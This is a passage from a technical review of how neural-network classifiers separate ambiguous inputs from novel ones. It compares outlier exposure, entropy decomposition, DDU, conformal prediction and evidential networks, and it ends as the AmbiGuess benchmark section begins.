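Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier are more hopeful about choosing a detector in advance. They note that the Mahalanobis distance was unstable on ImageNet until other researchers normalised the features, which suggests that the problem came from the features rather than from measuring distance. They also used the geometry of a network's training features to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors, without any novel examples. On a network design that the predictor had not seen, choosing the best detector from each shortlist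 cut the shortfall from the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single detector. However, a developer would still have to work out which detector on the shortlist was best.

### Hybrid scores, outlier exposure and larger models

If confidence and distance scores failed on different inputs, combining them would help. Li and colleagues put the two scores on a common scale and added them. The sum improved texture detection for some networks but had no clear advantage on the other two collections. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, was also inconsistent.

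Such a sum resembles the combined rule for rejection, but the two have different purposes. The combined rule includes label doubt because wrong labels can do harm. In a detector meant to find only novel inputs, label doubt raises the score of every ambiguous input and can cause false alarms.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, changes the training instead. The developer collects examples of unfamiliar inputs, called outliers, and trains the network to give every label the same probability on them. With $K$ classes, the network minimises

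$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right],$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. The first term rewards correct labels, and the second is lowest when all $K$ probabilities are equal.

Outlier exposure trains a network to give every label equal probability when an input is novel. In a two-class system, this means answering 50/50, which is also the correct answer for a fully ambiguous input. The two are easier to separate with ten classes, because a novel input should get 0.1 for every label, an entropy of 3.3 bits, while an input split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit. Outlier exposure is therefore a poor fit for a clinic that sorts scans only into "cancer" and "no cancer".

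Li and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of small photographs. It improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographic outliers used in training. It also reduced accuracy on familiar images, and reduced it by more than 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions. In effect, the method made the network uncertain about images it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

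Another option is to give the network an extra "none of these" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models trained on more data did better because they learn more varied features. But for DINOv2, a large image model from 2023, a linear classifier trained on the model's features for both familiar images and ImageNet-OOD had an AUROC below 0.95. A more flexible classifier, or one that used earlier layers, might find differences that a linear classifier misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible. Some networks also improved sharply because they had already been trained on the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD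 was drawn, so the test classes were not really novel to them.

A more accurate model of familiar data also doesn't always make a better detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. A detector that knows the familiar distribution exactly flags values far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of 0.86. One that simply flags high values gets 0.92, because novel inputs tend to be higher than familiar ones. The best detector ranks inputs by the ratio of the novel density to the familiar density, which depends on both distributions.

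### Splitting entropy into two parts

A single network's probabilities can't show whether its doubt comes from the input or from a lack of knowledge, but several networks can. Developers may train an ensemble of networks from different random starting points, or use a Bayesian method, which gives a probability distribution over the network's parameters. If $\theta$ stands for one version of the model, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts:

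$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Expected entropy is the average entropy of each model version's prediction and is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information measures how much the versions disagree and is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty. The table shows four cases with two versions and two labels.

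| First model | Second model | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three cases the average prediction is 50/50, so total entropy can't distinguish them, but mutual information can. It is zero when both models agree that the labels are equally likely and highest when each model is certain of a different label. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that a detector should therefore use disagreement between models, to avoid mistaking ambiguous inputs for novel ones. However, if all the models confidently give a novel input the same wrong label, as in the last row, mutual information is zero and the detector accepts the input.

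### Does disagreement disappear with more data?

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement cannot measure novelty either. A model trained on unlimited familiar data would become certain of its parameters. Its plausible versions would no longer disagree, so mutual information would be zero for every input, including novel ones. They demonstrated this with a linear last layer that classified a network's features as airplanes, dogs or trucks. As the training set grew, the layer's parameters became more certain, and detection worsened until it was close to a single model's.

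The argument assumes that familiar data eventually leaves only one possible model. That is reasonable for a linear layer, which has few parameters, but it isn't always true. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample with two kinds of input. All the training data is of the first kind, and its labels are coin flips. Inputs of the second kind either all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the training data gives no evidence about which. The mutual information for an input of the second kind is 1 bit, however many training examples there are, though one labelled example of that kind would reduce it to zero. For inputs of the first kind, it is always zero, so mutual information separates novel inputs from ambiguous ones perfectly in this example.

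D'Angelo and Henning describe the opposite case, in which there are only two possible models and they disagree about every input. Familiar data is enough to identify the right one, so no uncertainty remains, even for novel inputs. Whether a real model behaves like this or like Young's example depends on its prior over functions, meaning which relationships between inputs and labels are plausible under the model before training.

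They illustrate this with Gaussian processes, models that put a probability distribution directly on functions. A kernel sets how much the value of the function at one input reveals about its value at another. A common choice is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ is a length scale. If $\ell = 1$, the kernel is 0.61 for inputs a distance of 1 apart and 0.0003 for inputs 4 apart. Training data therefore reveals almost nothing about distant inputs, and uncertainty there stays close to its starting level. D'Angelo and Henning show that this uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, which is what a novelty detector needs.

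Ordinary neural networks imply different priors. For very wide networks with a standard design, D'Angelo and Henning could calculate the uncertainty exactly, so poor approximation did not cause their results. In a test on handwritten digits, the most uncertain familiar digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the two groups' uncertainties overlap, but not by how much.

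A prior that is good for detection may also be bad for prediction. In another example, the data followed a repeating pattern. A prior with repetition built in had about half the test error of the distance-based prior (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty did not rise away from the data because it implied that the pattern would continue there.

Defenders of Bayesian methods can therefore reply that a better prior may fix the problem. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), an ensemble whose prior let predictions vary over short distances detected novel inputs with an average AUROC of 0.844 on eight small datasets, compared with 0.749 for an ensemble with an ordinary network prior. The first prior's length scale, which sets the distance over which predictions vary, was the best of several tested, so its score may be overstated.

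Disagreement also works in some practical tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information detected novel images better than two other epistemic measures. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), which adapted language models to new tasks, mutual information separated novel text from film reviews and similar material with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81 at every training-set size. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian scores beat their ordinary counterparts with 5,000 training images or fewer. These results don't refute Li and colleagues, whose argument concerns very large training sets.

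An ensemble's disagreement may also differ from the true mutual information. Young tested a version of the two-kinds example in which the second kind has label 1 with a probability of either 10% or 90%. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits, as in the third row of the table. Eight small networks, trained across many simulated versions of the problem, all learned to answer 50/50, the average of the two possibilities. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, so the ensemble treated a novel input as purely ambiguous. Ensembles trained on one fixed dataset may keep disagreeing, but Young proved that in a simple linear case, how much they disagree depends on the size of the random starting weights.

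### Criticisms of the split

Even an exact calculation of mutual information may not measure ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a two-class model that has no information about an input and treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The total entropy is 1 bit, but the formula counts 0.72 bits as aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 as epistemic. If the input were a scan, a doctor reading these scores would conclude that it was mostly ambiguous, although all the doubt came from the model's ignorance. Mutual information reaches 1 bit only when the model divides its weight equally between probabilities of 0 and 1, which already rules out an ambiguous input. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between possible predictions more than ignorance.

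They also trained models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on near-squares and on irregular polygons. An ensemble classed the near-squares as mainly ambiguous, as expected, but showed more of both kinds of uncertainty for the polygons. A Bayesian approximation assigned almost all the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part in both tests. That isn't clearly wrong for the near-squares, because the training data contained only obviously tall or wide rectangles, so near-squares were novel as well as ambiguous.

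Small ensembles can distort the split further. Suppose four models give a label 100% probability and a fifth gives it 90%. The total entropy is 0.14 bits, and the formula classes two thirds of it as aleatoric, even though only one model is uncertain. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that aleatoric uncertainty must exceed epistemic uncertainty whenever a small ensemble is nearly certain. Larger networks tend to be more certain. In the paper's tests, they detected novel images better, but the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%.

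In the same tests, expected entropy, which is supposed to measure ambiguity, often detected novel images better than mutual information did. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model, where the aleatoric part of the uncertainty separated familiar from novel text most clearly. Aleatoric scores can therefore help detect novelty, but a high score is not reliable evidence that an input is ambiguous.

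*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes much of the confusion to treating estimates as the quantities they estimate. A model's expected entropy estimates how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited data, and its mutual information estimates how much that data would remove. Both estimates can be badly wrong when training data is limited, even in simple problems where every calculation is exact.

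They propose starting from a decision and its losses, as Chow did, and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. The reducible part is how much that loss would fall if the model received more data from a stated source. The source matters because thousands more ordinary ultrasound scans might leave the uncertainty about the scan with the implant unchanged, while a few labelled scans with implants could remove most of it.

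## Methods that report ambiguity and novelty separately

Three kinds of method could report ambiguity and novelty separately to the ultrasound clinic. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty computes a score for each from one network. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, which should contain several labels for an ambiguous input and be empty for a novel one. Evidential networks predict a distribution over label probabilities, and its shape should show how much evidence the network has for its prediction. All three can fail when a novel input has familiar features.

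### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti and colleagues designed Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) as a cheaper alternative to an ensemble. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers train an ordinary softmax classifier, with changes to its design that help keep different inputs apart in feature space.
2. They run the training set through the finished network once. For each class $c$, they calculate the average features $\mu_c$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ and the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training set.
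3. For a new input with features $z$, the system computes the feature density $q(z)$ given below.
4. If the density is below a threshold, the system reports the input as novel and ignores the label probabilities.
5. If the density is above the threshold, the system computes the softmax entropy. It reports the input as ambiguous if the entropy is high and accepts the label if it is low.

The density is a sum of one normal distribution (a Gaussian) per class:

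$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

An inconclusive but ordinary scan should have high density and high entropy, while the scan with the implant should have low density and could have any entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting a density threshold that about 99% of training inputs pass. More than 1% of new inputs of a familiar kind will probably fall below it, because a network fits its training examples more closely than new ones. Setting the threshold with held-out inputs would be more reliable.

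The Gaussians could also supply the label probabilities, making the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the Gaussians that best describe the features are usually not the ones that best predict labels. In their example, 4% of the labels are wrong, and the Gaussian model assigns almost all the probability to one label for an ambiguous point. DDU therefore uses the softmax layer to measure ambiguity and the Gaussians only to measure novelty.

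### Feature collapse and the distance constraint

Feature density can detect a novel input only if the input has unusual features. Training a classifier doesn't ensure this, because the network can discard any detail that doesn't help it choose between the known labels. Novel inputs can then end up with the same features as familiar ones, which *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls feature collapse. One example is the dogs that a network could not tell from cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

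van Amersfoort and colleagues show why this is hard to avoid with a problem that has two measurements. Both usually lie within a few units of zero, and only the first affects the label. An input with values of 1 and 1,000 is far outside the training data, but a good classifier may ignore the second value and treat the input as ordinary. If the second value is a medical measurement, a doctor would want an alert. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The labels are the same in both cases, so they can't teach the network which kind of measurement it has.

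One remedy is to require that distances between features roughly match distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d_I(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \;\le\; K_U\, d_I(x_1, x_2).$$

Here $f$ turns an input into features, $d_I$ is the distance between two inputs and $d_F$ is the distance between their features. If $K_L = 0.5$ and $K_U = 2$, two inputs that are 10 apart must have features between 5 and 20 apart. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, which the upper limit alone would allow, because a network that gave every input the same features would satisfy it.

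van Amersfoort and colleagues encourage both limits with a training penalty on how fast the network's output changes with its input. The two-sided version penalises both faster and slower change than a target rate, while the one-sided version penalises only faster change. On a small test with two crescent-shaped classes, the two-sided penalty made the network uncertain everywhere away from the data, and the one-sided penalty did much worse. They call their explanation of this speculative, because the penalty doesn't control every direction in which an input can change, so collapse is still mathematically possible.

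DDU replaces the penalty with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which are faster to train. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + g(x)$ instead of $g(x)$ and is less likely to lose the original information. Spectral normalisation caps how much each layer can stretch distances. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times as much as its input, two inputs a distance $d$ apart end up between $(1-c)d$ and $(1+c)d$ apart. With $c = 0.5$, a distance of 10 ends up between 5 and 15.

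This guarantees a minimum distance only if $c$ is below 1, and the guarantee weakens with each layer. After ten layers with $c = 0.5$, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.1% of the original distance. Mukhoti and colleagues set $c$ to 3 in one of their main tests, so that test had no guaranteed minimum. The case for DDU therefore depends on its experimental results.

Even a strict constraint might not help with the ultrasound implant. If distance is the difference between two images' pixels, a small implant changes the distance very little, so the constraint allows the features to change very little too.

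### Tests of DDU

Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST to test whether DDU could separate ambiguity from novelty. Half of it consists of ordinary digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, nearly all of them clear. For the other half, the researchers used a generative network to blend pairs of digits, such as a 4 and a 9, into ambiguous ones. Several classifiers supplied label probabilities for each blend, and the researchers drew its labels at random from those probabilities. The novel inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

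The table gives the AUROC for separating clothing from digits.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (no residual connections) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 (no residual connections) | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally badly on all three networks because the ambiguous digits and many pictures of clothing had similar entropy. Density was almost perfect with DDU's design, but on LeNet it did worse than entropy.

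Two features made the test easier. First, the researchers removed blends on which the classifiers disagreed, to exclude images that looked like no digit at all, but this also removed the blends most likely to look novel. Second, half of the training images were blends, so the Gaussians could be fitted to ambiguous digits as familiar inputs. Ambiguous inputs may be much rarer in a hospital's training data.

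Mukhoti and colleagues also used density to choose which images to label next. They started with 20 labelled digits and a pool of 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits, then repeatedly labelled the five that seemed most novel. With 240 labels, the DDU network reached 70% accuracy. When images were selected by entropy instead, accuracy never exceeded about 50%, because many of the selected digits were ambiguous and added little to training.

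The differences between methods are smaller on standard photographs. These AUROCs are for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Novel images | Entropy of one network | DDU density | Entropy of a five-network ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 (other classes) | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| Tiny ImageNet (other photographs) | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |

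DDU roughly matched the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation. Entropy also did well, which Mukhoti and colleagues attribute to the photographs in CIFAR-10 being mostly unambiguous. When few familiar images have high entropy, high entropy is a reasonable sign of novelty. A developer who tests a detector only on such clean data could therefore miss the problem that Dirty-MNIST revealed.

Spectral normalisation contributed less than the choice of network. Without it, the AUROC for house numbers fell only from 0.979 to 0.961. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached about 0.89 with or without it. The two networks differ in other ways too, so residual connections may not explain the whole gap.

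DDU was much weaker on ImageNet. When the novel images came from ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult collection, its AUROC was 0.59 on one residual network and 0.63 on a wider one. Both results were still better than those of entropy, which scored about 0.50, and disagreement within a three-network ensemble, which scored 0.55 to 0.58.

### Scores for each pixel

A driving system needs to know which part of an image is ambiguous or novel. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) applied DDU to a network that labels every pixel. Fitting separate Gaussians at each position in the image would take a lot of memory, but the researchers found that features of the same class were similar even at distant positions, so one Gaussian per class was enough for the whole image. The system can then produce one map of density and another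 of entropy.

The method was tested on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Entropy was high along the edges of objects, where it is often unclear which object a pixel belongs to. In one photograph, the network mislabelled a large patch. Density was low across the whole patch, while entropy was high only at its edges.

DDU took 264 milliseconds per image, about the same as the ordinary network. An ensemble of three networks took 876 milliseconds, and a method that runs one network five times with random parts switched off took 1,577. None of these methods met the researchers' rough limit of 200 milliseconds for real-time use, although the researchers had not tuned the competing methods for speed.

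At most thresholds, DDU was also better than the other methods at being uncertain about pixels it mislabelled and certain about pixels it labelled correctly. But mislabelled pixels are not necessarily novel, and the test included no novel objects, so this result is weak evidence that DDU would detect a novel object such as a bear in the road.

### Conformal prediction with a density for each class

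Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label. In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018) build the set by checking separately for each class whether the input looks like a member. They use empty sets to signal novelty, whereas earlier researchers had tried to avoid them.

Suppose the clinic has labelled scans of cancers and of benign lumps. It uses some of them to estimate how features are distributed within each class, written $\hat p(x \mid y)$, and keeps the rest for calibration. For each new scan $x$ and each label $y$, it then calculates a p-value:

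$$\text{p-value}(x, y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scans of class } y \text{ with density} \le \hat p(x \mid y)}{1 + \text{number of calibration scans of class } y}.$$

If the clinic has 99 calibration scans of cancers, and 39 of them are at least as unusual for a cancer as the new scan, the p-value for cancer is 40/100, or 0.40. At a 5% level, the set contains every label with a p-value above 0.05.

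| Scan | P-value for cancer | P-value for benign | Labels in the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 0.40 | 0.35 | Cancer, benign | Ambiguous |
| Typical cancer | 0.60 | 0.01 | Cancer | Accept |
| With an implant | 0.01 | 0.02 | None | Novel |

The p-values for different labels, unlike the labels' probabilities, don't have to sum to 1, so both p-values can be high for the inconclusive scan and both can be low for the scan with the implant.

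The clinic can also summarise the p-values without choosing a level. *Classification with Reject Option* describes two summary numbers, credibility (the largest p-value) and confidence (1 minus the second largest). The inconclusive scan has a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.65. The scan with the implant has a confidence of 0.99, because "cancer" hardly fits and "benign" fits slightly better. Only its credibility of 0.02 shows that neither label fits.

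### What the conformal guarantee covers

If new scans come from the same source as the calibration scans, the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the clinic has estimated the densities badly, though bad estimates make the sets less useful. Because each class has its own calibration scans, the 95% guarantee also applies within each class, so it still holds if the proportion of cancers changes.

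The guarantee also limits false alarms. An empty set never contains the correct label, so it always counts as an error. Since at most 5% of familiar inputs can lead to errors, at most 5% can get an empty set.

Sets with one wrong label use up the same allowance. With two classes, a set containing both labels is always correct, so the error rate among single-label sets is

$$\frac{\text{overall error rate} - \text{share of empty sets}}{\text{share of single-label sets}}.$$

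Suppose the overall error rate is 5%, 1% of sets are empty and 60% have one label. The error rate among single-label sets is then 0.04/0.60, or 6.7%. A doctor who saw only these answers and expected 5% to be wrong would underestimate the error rate. *Classification with Reject Option* reports that earlier papers miscalculated this rate.

The 95% is an average over familiar inputs, and coverage may be much lower for ambiguous ones. If 100 of 1,000 familiar scans are ambiguous, the clinic could give 50 of those 100 an empty set and still satisfy the guarantee. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem using microscope images of mouse bone, each with about 15 expert annotations. They used four standard conformal methods, which work from label probabilities, and aimed for 90% coverage. The sets contained a randomly drawn expert label about 90% of the time, but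 only 74% to 79% of the images had a set whose labels accounted for at least 90% of the experts' annotations.

There is no guarantee for novel inputs. If a novel scan has the features of a typical cancer, the set contains "cancer" and gives no sign of a problem. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) addresses this with BCOPS, a method that tunes the sets to the inputs the system will face in use, including novel ones. The method keeps the coverage guarantee for known classes, and the paper also provides a way to estimate how many novel inputs BCOPS detects. To use BCOPS, a clinic would need a batch of recent scans, but not their labels.

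### When class densities fail

Testing each class separately discards information about how the classes differ. Hechtlinger and colleagues tried their method on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using features from an existing network. The class with the highest density was correct for 72% of images, compared with 79% for the network's own classifier. But when they built sets designed to contain the correct label only 50% of the time, the sets averaged 2.7 labels, and 25% of images got an empty set. Many images resembled several classes well enough to pass each test, even if one class was clearly the best fit. A developer might mistake such an image for an ambiguous one.

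Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest lowering an input's score for one class if the input has a high density in the others. This sharpens the boundaries between classes, but engineers can no longer add a class without recalculating the scores for the old ones.

An ambiguous input can also get an empty set. In the earlier example of a network with one feature and class averages of 0 and 6, the input halfway between them has a p-value of about 0.003 for each class, so its set is empty. DDU would also mistake this input for a novel one, because only about 0.3% of familiar inputs have a lower density. If the averages were 0 and 3, the p-values would be about 0.13, and the set would correctly contain both labels. Both methods need ambiguous inputs to be common enough in the training data to count as familiar. Many networks learn to push their classes far apart, which may make this problem worse.

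### Why softmax-based sets lose the distinction

Many conformal methods use softmax probabilities instead of class densities. In the simplest version, the set contains every label whose probability is at least some threshold $t$. With two labels, the larger probability is always at least 0.5, so no input gets an empty set if $t$ is 0.5 or less. If $t$ is above 0.5, empty sets go to the inputs with probabilities closest to 50/50, as an ambiguous input's should be.

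Hechtlinger and colleagues point out that the same happens with any number of classes. An input is most likely to get an empty set when all its label probabilities are equal, even though the set should then contain every label. A novel input with a softmax probability of 0.99 gets a set with one label.

*Classification with Reject Option* treats an empty prediction set as a rejection for novelty and a two-label set as a rejection for ambiguity. Hofman and colleagues appear to disagree, writing that conformal prediction cannot clearly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The first paper's interpretation is reasonable if the scores measure how typical an input is of each class, but wrong if they are based on softmax probabilities. Even when the scores are based on class densities, poor density estimates might produce a two-label set, so such a set does not reliably indicate ambiguity.

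### Evidential and prior networks

An evidential network predicts a distribution over the label probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, whereas an ordinary classifier predicts a single probability for each label. With $K$ labels, the Dirichlet distribution has $K$ parameters, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, each equal to 1 plus the evidence for its label. If $S$ is their sum, the average probability of label $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the vacuity, $K/S$, which is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

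| Parameters | Average probabilities | Shape of the distribution | Vacuity | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50/50 | Flat | 1 | Novel |
| (50, 50) | 50/50 | Peaked at the centre | 0.02 | Ambiguous |
| (99, 1) | 99/1 | Peaked near one label | 0.02 | Clear |

An ordinary classifier would return 50/50 for each of the first two rows. In an evidential network, the flat distribution means every probability of cancer is equally plausible, and the one peaked at the centre means the probability is very likely close to 50%. Vacuity also avoids a problem that Wimmer and colleagues found with mutual information, which counts only 0.28 bits of the flat distribution's uncertainty as epistemic.

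The difficulty is teaching a network when to predict a flat distribution. Prior networks learn this by training on outliers, with a flat distribution as the target for each one. This lets them represent the difference between ambiguity and novelty even when there are only two labels, which outlier exposure cannot do. But like outlier exposure, they depend on which outliers the developer has collected.

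Other evidential networks train only on familiar inputs. Each training example has one recorded label, which says nothing about how wide the distribution should be. The width therefore comes from the training formula. One common version minimises the average squared error,

$$\sum_k \left[ (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1} \right],$$

where $\hat p_k = \alpha_k / S$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. The second term shrinks as $S$ grows, so the formula always rewards more evidence. To counter this, developers add a penalty for evidence that supports any label other than the recorded one.

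The balance between the two depends on the weight of the penalty. Suppose the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a flat distribution, there are two labels, and inputs of a familiar kind get each label half the time. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the best parameters are about (25, 25), which gives a vacuity of 0.04 and correctly indicates ambiguity. With a weight of 1, they are about (1.12, 1.12), which gives a vacuity of 0.89, so the familiar input looks novel. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fall as data accumulates, but more examples change neither result, because training minimises an average over examples.

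Hofman and colleagues tested this kind of network with a weight of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. On both datasets it was worse than an ordinary network at detecting novel images. They take this as support for earlier criticism that evidential networks don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Vacuity was still higher for novel images than for familiar ones much more often than chance, so it may be usable as a score even if its size has no clear meaning.

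Posterior networks are an attempt to give the evidence a firmer basis. They set

$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k),$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$ and $p(z \mid k)$ is the density of the input's features in that class. Evidence then grows with the amount of data and disappears far from it, which answers the objection in principle. In practice, the densities come from learned features and so are vulnerable to feature collapse. Hofman and colleagues found that posterior networks were barely better than chance on ImageNet. A later version had an AUROC of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which means that it usually assigned more evidence to novel images than to familiar ones.

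### How the methods compare in 2026

The methods differ in what they need and in how they fail.

| Method | Data needed | Cost in use | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | Labelled familiar inputs | One run of the network and one Gaussian per class | Novel inputs have familiar features, or ambiguous inputs are rare in training |
| Conformal sets with class densities | Labelled familiar inputs, some kept for calibration | One run of the network and one density estimate per class | As for DDU, and sets become large when there are many similar classes |
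| Evidential network | Labelled familiar inputs | One run of the network | The evidence reflects training settings instead of knowledge |
| Prior network | Labelled familiar inputs and outliers | One run of the network | Novel inputs differ from the training outliers |

Most of the favourable results for these methods come from the papers that introduced them. Hofman and colleagues' benchmark is a more recent, independent test that covers DDU and evidential networks but not conformal sets with class densities. The table gives AUROCs for novel images that are similar to the familiar classes and for ones that are less similar.

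| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, less similar | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, less similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.890 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.837 | 0.887 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

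DDU kept its advantage on CIFAR-10, where it matched the ensemble. On ImageNet, it did slightly better than an ordinary network on less similar images but much worse on similar ones. This may be because the ImageNet networks started from weights trained without spectral normalisation, and 20 further rounds of training may not have been enough to reshape their features. The result is still relevant to the many developers who adapt existing networks in this way.

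The credal wrapper, which did best or nearly best in every column, uses the same ten networks as the ensemble. For each label, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives. It then finds the lowest and highest entropy possible within those ranges. The lowest entropy measures ambiguity, and the gap between the lowest and highest entropy measures epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict 90/10 and 10/90, for example, the lowest entropy is 0.47 bits and the highest is 1 bit, so the gap is 0.53 bits.

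The main drawback of ensembles is the computation they require. Training on ImageNet took about 3 hours for a single network and 25 hours for an ensemble, and an ensemble of ten also needs ten runs for every new image. Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles to developers who need good results across several tasks, and DDU to those who have the computing power for only one network. However, their novelty tests don't measure false alarms on ambiguous images separately.

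## Laboratory tests with ambiguity built into the data

Hofman and colleagues' benchmark has the usual design for a novelty test, in which one collection of images is familiar and the others are novel. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) used the same design in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to compare a new detector with 11 others. Such a test can reveal false alarms on ambiguous images only if the familiar collection contains enough such images. Weiss and colleagues found only 18 possibly ambiguous digits among the 10,000 in the MNIST test set. How a detector ranks those 18 against the novel images can change its AUROC by at most 0.0018, which is too little to notice. Researchers have therefore built ambiguity into test data.

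### Making ambiguous images with known labels

Weiss and colleagues wrote a generator called AmbiGuess, which blends two classes in five steps:

1. For each pair of classes, such as 4 and 9, the researchers train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (here, two) and rebuilds the image from them. They use only two classes at a time because, with all ten digits, the path from the 0s to the 7s might run through the 4s.
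2. During training, a second network pushes the compressed images into two separate clusters, for example around the points (−3, 0) and (3, 0), which leaves a nearly empty gap between them.
3. The researchers pick points in the gap. They favour areas where a small step changes the image a lot, so that the results vary.
4. The autoencoder turns each point into an image, and the second network estimates the probability of each class there.
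5. The researchers keep a test image if its two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the most lopsided label is 62.5/37.5. For training images, they allow a difference of 0.4.

This produced 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of two collections, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing.

To check the images, the researchers trained classifiers on a mix of normal and ambiguous digits. These classifiers chose the recorded label for 53% of the ambiguous test digits, about what random guessing between two labels would give. They ranked the intended pair of labels highest for 95% of the digits. Classifiers trained only on normal digits did so for 32%, and they were more confident, with an average entropy of 0.73 compared with 1.22 for the classifiers trained on the mix. The ambiguous digits were also novel to the classifiers trained only on normal digits, so Weiss and colleagues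 used mixed training data in all their detector tests.

Weiss and colleagues also criticise the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST, because Mukhoti and colleagues used classifier-based uncertainty scores to decide which blends to keep. Testing other uncertainty scores on images selected this way is circular and may favour detectors that resemble the filter. Weiss and colleagues also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous digits had labels with no ambiguity.

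AmbiGuess still relies on a network for its label probabilities. No panel of people checked them, but the researchers looked through 300 images from each collection. They considered only a few of the digits bad, such as an obvious 0 whose label also gave 1 a high probability. The clothing images are less realistic. Hardly any real item could be either a shoe or a bag, so many of the images look like one item laid over another.

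### Sixteen detectors on the same images

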